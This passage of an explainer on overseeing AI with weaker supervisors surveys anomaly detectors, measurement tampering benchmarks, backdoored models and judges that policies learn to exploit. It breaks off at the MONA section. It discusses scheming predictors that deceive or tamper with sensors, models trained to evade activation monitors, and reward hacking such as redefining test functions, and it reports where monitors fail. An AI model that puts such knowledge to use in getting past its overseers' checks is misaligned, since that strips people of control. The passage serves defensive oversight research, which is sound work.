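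Raising ε to 0.005 would let the algorithm leave out the distortions, but it would also cause more false alarms, because the algorithm could then leave out any harmless mechanism that accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation. Training should discourage the distortions, since they make the forecasts slightly worse, but the penalty is tiny, and a predictor that understood the detector could have good reason to accept it.

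### Harmless changes raise the same alarm

Other facts besides the state of the switch can stay constant in training. In the interview with Filan, Xu gave the example of an AI trained only on dates up to 2023. In 2024, a fact that was true throughout training becomes false, and the detector may raise the alarm for the same reason as on day 50. Filan added that the date can affect a lot of a model's behaviour, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot argued with users about what year it was.

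Harmless changes can cause many false alarms even if each one is very rare. Suppose a forecast depends on 10,000 quantities that never varied in training, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing on a new input for some harmless reason. If the changes are independent, about 9.5% of new inputs will trigger an alarm. A change of year is worse, because it affects every later input until developers update the trusted set.

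Xu's argument for a low false alarm rate applies when new inputs come from the same source as the trusted set. It would help against a predictor that betrays people at random, say once in a trillion forecasts. But a scheming predictor is more likely to wait for evidence that training is over. By definition, the inputs have changed by then, so the argument gives no guarantee in the case the detector has to handle. An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* counted false alarms among the objections that worried them most.

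Christiano's remedy for false alarms could make the problem with a misaligned predictor worse. Comparing two sensors lets the detector accept a new defence if the diamond's safety still explains why the readings agree. But a misaligned predictor could model a fictional vault in which the diamond is safe and forecast both readings from that. The readings would agree because they share a cause inside the predictor, and the predictor may use the same machinery for them as it does for honest forecasts. The two-sensor test might therefore accept the deceptive forecasts. The simpler detector would flag both these forecasts and the new defence.

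Christiano points out that developers who care only about deception may not need the remedy, as long as people can check the cases the detector flags.

### Finding explanations that include the decision

All of this assumes that someone can find the explanation, which is hard partly because every explanation has to leave some facts unexplained. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains why the president had that name, so an explanation has to take it as a given fact about the data. But if the explanation could also take "this model tells the truth" as given, it would leave out the model's decision to be honest, and a convincing lie would count as normal.

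In 2025, the former ARC researcher saw no principled way to separate these cases. ARC then planned to give the search for explanations a limited budget and reward it for covering what mattered most. The search might waste that budget on connections the model doesn't represent. For example, a model might represent that apples fall and that the moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that worked out this connection might never reach the deception.

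ARC gave a more definite answer in 2026, saying that explanations may take facts about the data as given but must derive everything the network computes from those facts. ARC also argues that "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model, so a method that favours simple facts won't start from it. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, treats a similar statement, "it normally acts normally", as a simpler but worse explanation than one that includes the model's rare bad behaviour. The disagreement is partly about what "simple" means. The statement is short in English, but a mathematical description of everything it covers would be very long. ARC's answer seems right in principle, but nobody has shown that a search for explanations of a large model would avoid starting from such a statement.

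The practical results are far behind the theory. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) defines an explanation as a way to estimate a model's loss (how badly it does its task) from how the model works. The models in the collection have fewer than 1,500 parameters, while a frontier model can have a trillion or more. ARC describes studying three of them, and it fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

Since 2025, ARC has mostly worked on a more basic problem, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as beating random sampling at understanding what networks output. Sampling means running the model many times and checking its outputs. It would miss a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, an example from Jacob Hilton of ARC in *Low probability estimation*. On small transformers with one to four layers, Hilton's team found that methods examining the model's internals beat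 simple sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that don't examine them.

Reading the finished network may not be enough either. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's reasoning were hidden that well in its weights, no detector could find the decision to lie. In a recent account of its research, the Alignment Research Center therefore proposes to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, so that developers would know about a piece of reasoning from the time the network learned it.

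In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who leads the centre again, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. The 10% isn't an estimate for anomaly detection alone, which would need further work even with those explanations.

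### Asking about consequences instead of reasons

With good enough explanations, developers might not need to define a normal reason. In replies to readers of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests estimating how likely it is that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated a given incident. If the estimate is based on how the model works, it should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over, because it would include the effects of the attempt without identifying what the model was trying to do.

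This avoids the same-reason objection, because the paperclip predictor's goal doesn't matter if the estimate follows the consequences of its lie. But the estimate would stay low if the takeover was so thorough that an investigation would find nothing wrong. Developers could ask about an investigation at the most revealing moment, with all AI systems shut down. Christiano thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants but still be far from foolproof. To close the remaining gap, developers would again have to ask what causes the observations.

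### Could the proposal ever turn out wrong?

Kumar also argued that the proposal can't fail, which would make it empty. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts that the diamond will look safe, knows that it isn't safe, and still makes the forecast for the usual reason. But if the predictor knows that the diamond isn't safe, the usual explanation for its forecast no longer applies. On this view, the proposal solves the problem only by redefining "the predictor knows" as "the explanation differs".

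Christiano disagreed, partly because much of the plan could fail in ordinary ways. Researchers might not find a workable definition of an explanation, or the one they find might raise too many false alarms. Christiano also named evidence that would count against the central idea. One example would be a predictor that clearly seems to distinguish two mechanisms when no explanation separates them. More direct evidence would be a plausible account of how training could produce a predictor with a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, where every explanation of its normal behaviour also covers the tampering.

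Kumar and Varma had each tried to sketch such a case. The predictor might have a concept that resembles "the same diamond is still there" but differs from ours. If a robber exploited the difference, the predictor could apply its usual reasoning to a theft. Christiano doubted that anyone could spell out what would physically happen to the diamond and what the predictor would compute. If the predictor was wrong about what the camera would show, developers could train it on the new footage. If it predicted the footage correctly, Christiano expected its explanation of the theft to differ somewhere from the normal one.

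The charge of emptiness is too strong, but Kumar was right that without a definition of "explanation", defenders can always say that the right explanation would have caught the problem. Christiano partly accepted this, comparing the proposal to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge before anyone knows how the first one went. The Alignment Research Center's later search for mechanisms that nobody can tell apart is one attempt to test the idea without waiting for that. Tests on models with planted backdoors are another, especially if the defender must choose a detector before the attacker chooses the backdoor.

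### Who checks the detector?

Charlie Steiner, also commenting on the proposal, worried about a regress. If a second AI has to judge whether the first is reasoning normally, a third may have to check the second. And if developers understand reasoning well enough to trust the second AI unchecked, they should be able to build a trustworthy first AI and do without the second.

Christiano replied that the proposal involves only a search for explanations and sub-explanations, not a second AI that judges what is weird. The search may be hard, but a simple procedure could check each result. Developers could ask an untrusted AI for explanations, much as they can accept a formal proof from someone they don't trust.

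This is the best version of the claim that a weak supervisor can oversee a strong model, because checking explanations would be much easier than finding them. It depends on a precise test of explanations, which doesn't exist yet. An untrusted AI could also fail to report the one sub-explanation that exposes its lie. The developers could confirm that every sub-explanation they had was valid, but they wouldn't see that one was missing. They would have to trust the search to be thorough, even if they didn't have to trust each result.

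### Starting from a slower model that people trust

ARC has also studied an easier problem called *safe distillation*. Suppose developers trust a weak model that can match a stronger one when given a very long time to reason. They train the stronger model to give the same answers quickly, but worry that it will betray them after deployment. The detector has to flag when the stronger model's answer differs from the one the weak model would have given, without running the weak model.

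This avoids having to decide what counts as a normal reason. An anomaly is now a disagreement with the trusted model, whatever the fast model's goal. The fast model had to learn to give the trusted model's answers, so its internals may well contain enough information to predict them.

It is much less clear how the detector would use the slow model. One idea is to match the parts of the two models that do the same job, but there may be no such parts. A chess program that searches every possible continuation and a neural network that picks good moves without searching may often choose the same move, even though nothing in the network corresponds to the search. Matching a long written chain of reasoning to a single pass through a network could be just as hopeless, especially if the slow model also searches the web or consults people. Without such a match, developers would again have to look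 for unusual mechanisms in the fast model alone.

Developers could run the slow model on a random sample of answers. If they checked 1% of answers and the fast model couldn't predict which, they would almost certainly catch a model that lied thousands of times, but they would have only a 1% chance of catching a single decisive lie.

### Half-finished tampering

In another proposal from ARC, developers could remove parts of a plan, ask the predictor for new forecasts, and reject the plan if any forecast shows two cameras disagreeing. To hide a missing diamond from two cameras, an AI has to fake both feeds. If it fakes only one, that camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. An AI that honestly protects the diamond might fail if it does only half its work, but both cameras will still show the same outcome.

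This could allow an unfamiliar defence without also allowing tampering, which the basic algorithm struggles to do. But it has gaps even when the predictor is honest:

- A plan with 50 parts has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, so developers would need an efficient way to choose which to test.
- If the plan is to hire someone to fake both feeds, removing that step removes all the tampering at once, and the cameras never disagree.
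- If a robber is trying to fake the feeds and the AI defends every camera, removing half the defence lets the robber fake only some of them. The test would reject an honest plan.

ARC hopes to remove parts of the explanation of why a plan works instead of parts of the plan. An explanation could include, as separate facts, that the hired person will fake the first feed and that they will then fake the second. But it will also include facts such as the strength of gravity, and nobody knows whether removing one of those would also make the cameras disagree.

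A misaligned predictor causes a more basic problem, because the test relies on its forecasts. If it falsifies its forecast for the full plan, it can also forecast that the cameras will match under every partial plan. Developers could add noise to its internal activations in the hope of making its false forecasts inconsistent. That might expose poorly constructed deception, but noise can also make an honest predictor contradict itself.

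### After an alarm

Developers can check a predictor's forecast about a plan before anyone carries the plan out, which is an advantage over a system that acts by itself. If the detector flags the forecast, they can choose another plan, unless it flags every plan that would work. *MAD Agenda* warns that switching off a flagged AI could itself be catastrophic if people were relying on it for something important.

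Most alarms may be false. If one forecast in a million is a lie and the detector flags 1% of honest forecasts, developers will get about 10,000 false alarms for every real one, and they could easily start to ignore the alarms.

Christiano and Xu both suggest taking the system offline and retraining it on the flagged case. To retrain it, developers need to know the right answer. The surest way to check a forecast is to carry out the plan and look at the camera, but the alarm is a warning against doing that. If developers wrongly decide that the forecast was honest and add it to the trusted set, the detector will start to classify that kind of dishonest forecast as normal.

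Retraining the predictor by penalising only the lies that the detector catches could make it honest, but it could also teach it to lie in ways that the detector misses. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that an AI whose goal is to avoid penalties has a reason to stop people from detecting its misbehaviour and regaining control. Developers would then need a detector that keeps working while the predictor learns to evade it, which is much harder than catching a lie from a predictor that was never trained against the detector.

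## How well anomaly detectors have worked on language models

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that the Alignment Research Center's algorithm needs, so researchers have tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. To score a detector, they need to know exactly when the model reaches its answers in an abnormal way, so they build in the abnormal behaviour themselves.

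### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. For addition, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. In another task, the model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's rule depends only on whether words such as "not" and "never" appear. They made 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks.

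Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Both characters reject 12 + 14 = 30, for example. A mechanistic detector should flag Bob's answer even when it is right, because the model reached it in the wrong way.

The trusted set contains only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, and the detector has to separate Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This test imitates the position of supervisors who can check only easy cases, and it penalises a detector that treats every hard question as an anomaly.

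The models still represented the right answers in Bob's context. A probe trained on Alice's easy questions closed 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers on Bob's hard ones. In this respect a quirky model resembles a predictor that contains more accurate information than it outputs.

### A detector based on distance

The simplest detector needs no examples of abnormal behaviour:

1. Run the model on the trusted set and record its activations at one layer, which are several thousand numbers for each input.
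2. Calculate their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together.
3. For a new input with activations x, calculate the *Mahalanobis distance*, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
4. Flag the input if the distance is above a threshold, for instance one that only 1% of normal inputs exceed.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. A new input at (2, 2) would have a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean, while one at (1, −1) would have a distance of 4.5. The second input is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger because the two activations usually rise and fall together.

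Step 3 fails if there are fewer trusted examples than activations, because Σ then has no inverse. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) still uses this detector as a baseline and avoids the problem by adding a small constant to each variance.

In a variant, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, then measured distances between the probes' outputs instead of between the raw activations. The average AUC was 0.95.

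A detector with a high AUC can still miss many abnormal inputs when it is set to flag few normal ones. If the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 that flags 1% of normal inputs will catch only half of the abnormal ones. At the same rate of false alarms, a detector with an AUC of 0.82 will catch about 15%, and one with an AUC of 0.74 about 8%.

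### Harder names and a different model

EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later pointed out that the early result also had a flaw. Every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and no abnormal prompt did, so a detector could succeed just by responding to the missing name. Such a detector would also flag an honest character called Carol.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set had four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions had the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones, so a detector could no longer pick out the Bob-like names just because they were unfamiliar. For Mistral 7B, this change made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on some.

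They then compared Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AUCs for detectors that they fitted only to the trusted set.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
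| Implication or contradiction | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. The "best" columns overstate how well detectors would perform in practice, because they show whichever detector turned out to work best on each task. A developer would have to choose a detector without knowing which kind of abnormal behaviour to expect.

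Some of the detectors' poor results on Llama occurred because there was little to detect. On the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama had not really learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on the test questions. The science task was also lopsided, because "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones.

The averages for Llama include these tasks, which exaggerates its difference from Mistral. The comparison is fairer on the five tasks where both models had learned the quirk and have results. One of the better detectors, the *local outlier factor*, compares an input's distance from its nearest trusted neighbours with how tightly those neighbours cluster. On these five tasks it averages 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama. Most of that difference comes from the population task, where it scores 0.99 for Mistral and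 0.58 for Llama.

### Why detection failed on Llama

EleutherAI found that one quantity explained the simple detector's performance well:

separation = (distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob)² / total variance of the activations

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation between the two clusters was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's clusters were closer together than Mistral's, but the separation explains little about why. Developers also can't use it as a warning, because they would need examples of the abnormal behaviour to calculate it.

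Llama also followed Bob's rules less confidently. This can't fully explain the poor detection, since detection was also poor on the sentiment task, where Llama's quirk was strong. EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because a model could apparently develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice without these detectors reliably catching it, and then gave the work a lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to show whether capability makes detection harder.

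### Do these detectors find abnormal reasoning?

A Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a model's activations are, but not whether they affected the answer. Johnston and colleagues also tried *attribution patching*, which is closer to the original idea. It estimates how much the model's answer would change if the output of one internal component were replaced with its average value. The detector then looks for unusual patterns in these estimated effects.

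This raised the local outlier factor's AUC from 0.51 to 0.96 on Mistral's implication task. Across all tasks, however, it did no better than activations for Mistral (0.85 for both) and slightly worse for Llama (0.73 against 0.76). Simply combining the two kinds of information did not help.

Running several activation-based detectors would add little protection, because they mostly failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the simple detector's AUC correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a detector that counted internal features never active on the trusted set.

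The detectors worked about as well when Alice and Bob agreed as when they disagreed. For Mistral, the simple detector's AUCs were 0.83 and 0.79 respectively. This could mean that it recognised Bob's method even when the answer was right, as a mechanistic detector should. But fine-tuning also teaches the model to sort names into two groups, and the detector may have detected the group instead of the method. Mistral's results on modular addition suggest the second explanation, because the model had barely learned to behave differently for Bob on that task, but the detectors still separated the two groups of names very well.

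Developers can detect abnormal behaviour better if they don't need a warning the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues also fitted detectors to a mixture of trusted examples and unlabelled test examples, some of them abnormal. The best of these detectors averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Such a detector can pick out a kind of behaviour that recurs many times, but it would be little use against a predictor that gives a deceptive answer only once, at a decisive moment.

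### Tampering with measurements

The closest test to the diamond in the vault is an older one from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which represents the vault as a short computer program. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

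In one example, the protector replaces the shine reading and the description with fixed values, and the robber then takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. All three measurements still indicate a diamond. The researchers trained a small language model to predict such measurements, which it did well, and then tried to use its internals to tell real diamonds from fake readings.

The trusted examples contained only simple actions that could not falsify every reading. The untrusted ones also included unfamiliar actions, some of which left the diamond safe. A good detector therefore had to accept new kinds of safe outcome while rejecting new kinds of tampering. Experiments with the quirky models hardly test this ability.

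In one technique, Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise failed tampering, where only some of the measurements indicate a diamond, hoping it would also recognise successful tampering. Such inconsistency probably means that something has interfered with the measurements, and developers can see it without knowing where the diamond is. ARC's later idea of removing parts of a plan relies on similar evidence.

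They tested this and other techniques on four datasets:

| Dataset | What counts as a fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but all three measurements indicate one | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI fools the auditor instead of making the money | The inconsistency probe did best but was far from perfect |
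| Edited texts | A text has the expected features for some other reason | The inconsistency probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on true labels |
| Computer programs | A program passes the listed tests but is wrong | No technique beat the simple baselines |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the diamond results came to those of a probe trained on the true labels. The diamond test was also easier than a real vault would be, because Roger and colleagues left out cases where the diamond was safe but some measurement would have been positive even without it, which made up half of the generated data. The last two datasets contained no strong evidence from failed tampering, which may be why the techniques did worse on them. A careful AI might also leave no such evidence.

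### Newer detectors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that changes the model's weights instead of comparing activations. It makes many small random changes, keeping the weights close to their original values. After each change, it measures how well the model still predicts its original answers to the new input and to each trusted input. If two answers depend on the same mechanisms, a change that worsens the prediction of one should tend to worsen the prediction of the other. The detector flags the new input if its results have a low average correlation with those of the trusted inputs.

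The tests used models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. One 2-billion-parameter Gemma model answered normally unless the user's biography described a software engineer, in which case it wrote a fixed hostile sentence. The Mahalanobis detector was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55, while the new detector reached 0.98.

This is a large improvement, but the hostile sentence was nothing like the normal answers, so the detector may partly have responded to what the model wrote. A quirky model is a better test because both characters answer only "true" or "false". Keenan and colleagues got a perfect score on quirky addition, but they left out the step from easy to hard questions and had all the test examples available at once. Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.00 on addition with simpler methods. The population and sentiment tasks, where detection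 failed on Llama, would be much more informative.

The method is also slow. It took 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B and about 12 seconds on the Gemma model, where detectors that read activations took 0.1 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to choose which inputs to check this way, but the better method would then not be run on any input that the faster detector missed.

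Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical use of Mahalanobis distance in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a *guard model*, a classifier that recognises unsafe conversations, and tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training data. They then added a detector for unusual activations in the guard model. With or without the detector, the system flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

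| Unfamiliar misbehaviour | Caught by the guard model | Caught with the detector added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 65% |
| Scheming | 37% | 48% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 54% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 88% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 1% | 3% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 3% | 9% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 2% |

The average over these seven rises from 31% to 38%. The paper's headline figures, 39% and 45%, also count familiar kinds of misbehaviour. The detector still misses nearly all the insecure code and most of the deception about tools. Because it reads the guard model and not the assistant, it can find unusual conversations but can't tell when the assistant gives an ordinary-looking answer for unusual reasons.

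Harmless changes can also trigger false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined system flagged 98% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's trusted data cut false alarms to 8%, and the system caught no less misbehaviour. This is an easy fix if people can confirm that the flagged cases are harmless, as they could here.

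### Planted quirks and real deception

Fine-tuning gave the quirky models a second way of answering and a simple cue for when to use it. In this they resemble a predictor with a separate switch between honest and deceptive answers. A predictor that gives deceptive answers for the same reason it previously gave honest ones may have no such switch, so a detector that caught every Bob case might still miss its deception.

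The researchers also knew that their trusted sets were clean, because they had made or checked them. Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of contaminated trusted sets, using an image classifier with a backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger the detector was supposed to catch, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for one version of the method and from almost 1.00 to 0.88 for another. Images with a different trigger did almost no harm.

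The quirky models and the measurement predictors also had no goal of avoiding detection. Researchers have found that models can be trained to look ordinary to detectors that read their activations. Keenan and colleagues' method still caught one such model, but the model had not been trained to evade that method.

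## How to design oversight when the supervisor is weaker

Debate helps only some judges, and anomaly detectors have missed even behaviour that researchers planted. Developers with a weak supervisor will therefore need several safeguards, each of which addresses only one kind of failure and has drawbacks.

### Choosing a judge by the mistakes it accepts

Size and benchmark scores only roughly predict how well a judge will resist exploitation, and even its starting AUC on the policy's own answers predicted only part of the exploitation that Wang measured. Developers can check more directly by giving the policy problems with known answers and counting how many of its wrong answers the judge accepts. With 300 wrong answers, they can estimate a false positive rate near 20% to within about five percentage points. They should repeat the check during training, because the policy's mistakes change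 as it learns which answers the judge accepts.

A flaw in the judge matters only if the policy comes across it. Final answers in maths are usually marked with a box, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept any answer without one. One policy wrote only five unboxed answers out of 76,800 and never exploited the flaw. In another case, the policy began exploiting it at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. Checking the policy's current answers will find flaws that it is already close to using, but not those it may discover later.

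Whether a policy learns to exploit its judge also depends partly on chance. Zhou trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on its own verdicts five times, changing only the random seed, and the policy learned to exploit the judge in three of the runs. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

The pattern of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems. The model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests, and a monitor penalised answers it classified as cheating. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were right only 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model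 can't learn to exploit random errors. When trained against a real judge, the model more often included reassuring explanations and printed test results in its cheating answers.

Wong and colleagues also compared four language models as judges. The judges were about equally accurate before the policy was trained, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy as training went on. All four were far larger than the policy, so the result supports using more capable judges but doesn't show that a judge weaker than the policy would be reliable.

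### Does a judge from another model family help?

A judge from the policy's own family may share its mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree if their accuracies stayed the same but they made their mistakes independently. Nine judges marked other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

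Choosing a supervisor from a different model family only partly solves the problem of shared errors, because capable models tend to make the same mistakes whoever built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This rate was about two percentage points higher when the same company built both models, and more than five points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

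Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked correct answers wrong when they differed from its own. A weak supervisor can therefore hold back a strong policy even if the policy never exploits it. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors on each model against true answers.

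Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why less similar errors may not help much. If two judges have false positive rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors on false claims have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both judges will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving one judge's false positive rate instead reduces it to 6.3%.

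Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models whose verdicts they read from internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. These models judged fixed claims, and no policy was training against them.

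Using a judge from a different model family than the policy may help keep the judge's hidden leanings out of the policy. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits passed from judge to policy through the judge's scores. The average effect across 46 settings was 0.016 on the paper's scale when both were the same model. It was 0.002, which could be chance, when the judge came from another family. Judges may also be more lenient toward models from their own family, though the evidence is slight. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), where two judges differed, the one from the agent's own family was more lenient, but the check covered only 48 labelled examples.

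Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. A panel of n such judges is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

independent ones, or 2.2 in this case. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. Panels can also share a mistaken doubt. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes policies that learned to refuse questions they could answer because their judges doubted that kind of answer, and a panel didn't remove the problem.

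Wong and colleagues found that the tricks a policy learned against one judge also worked on others. Accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training, and by 30–34% for three judges that came from other developers and were not used in training. A second judge is still worth having, but developers should choose it mainly for how few of the policy's wrong answers it accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Developers ask two judges, in separate questions, whether a claim and its opposite are true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as correct agreement.

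### Paying the policy to fool its supervisor

During ordinary training, a policy may by chance not find a flaw in its supervisor, so developers can test the supervisor by adding a reward for exploiting such flaws. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, the policy earned a bonus when its supervisor's score exceeded that of a more reliable supervisor. The policy, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, gave one-word clues in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A good clue leads the other player to guess many target words and no forbidden ones.

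One simulated supervisor ignored two of the four forbidden words. After ordinary training, it gave the policy an average score of 4.22 when the true score was 2.78. With the bonus, it still gave 4.00 when the true score was only 1.73, so the bonus exposed a much worse failure than ordinary training had.

When a critic pointed out forbidden words, the true score stayed at 2.87 despite the bonus. When the supervisor underestimated how likely some forbidden words were to be picked, the critic couldn't correct the error, and the true score was 2.40. Each form of help fixed only the flaw it was built for, partly because the simulated flaws were so simple. The test also requires a reliable supervisor for comparison, so developers would have to run it on tasks they can check and hope the results carry over.

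### Repairing the reward with expert feedback

Developers can also correct a reward model while the policy trains. Ye and Benton studied how to do this when expert reviews are scarce in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). Their expert was a stronger model than the policy, so the experiment doesn't cover experts who can't understand the policy's work.

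One policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for alignment experiments. Versions of Claude Opus played the expert. A *proxy*, made from the same model as the policy, gave the rewards. In outline, the method was:

1. Train the policy against the proxy, stopping before or soon after the expert's scores start to fall.
2. Have the expert write reviews of the policy's latest answers.
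3. Use the reviews to update the proxy, then continue training.

The table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores each version achieved.

| Proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by changing its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Updated by fine-tuning on the reviews | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

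Giving the proxy new instructions helped little after the first update, and for research plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better, provided the proxy learned from the expert's written comments. In the story task, when the proxy was trained only on numerical scores, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update.

Expert time remains the main constraint. Direct training used roughly 100,000 reviews, so a tenfold reduction still leaves about 10,000. At ten minutes each, those would take around 1,700 hours.

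Ye and Benton also measured success by the expert's own scores, so a policy that exploited the expert's blind spots would have counted as successful. If the expert were weaker than the policy, each update could teach the proxy the expert's mistakes. The method might still help if people who can't judge an answer quickly can judge it with more time or the help of a debate.

### Knowing when to stop

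Stopping training early limits exploitation, but developers need true labels to tell when the policy's performance has peaked. Even with true labels, a small decline is hard to detect. Developers would have to check about 4,000 answers at each of two points in training to show that a drop in accuracy from 72% to 70% was not just noise, if they used different problems each time.

Ye and Benton had the expert review about 100 answers every 50 steps when they updated the proxy by changing its instructions. These checks and the choice between possible proxies used most of their review budget. The point at which exploitation began also varied from run to run, so developers can't find it in one run and reuse it in others. Ye and Benton found exploitation difficult to reverse, so stopping much too early is safer than stopping too late, but it gives up some of the improvement that training was meant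 to produce.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Another way to limit optimisation is to limit how far ahead the reward reaches. This is the idea behind MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method from Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate result and for how good an idea the supervisor thinks it is:

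ordinary credit for step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA's credit for step t = rₜ + approvalₜ

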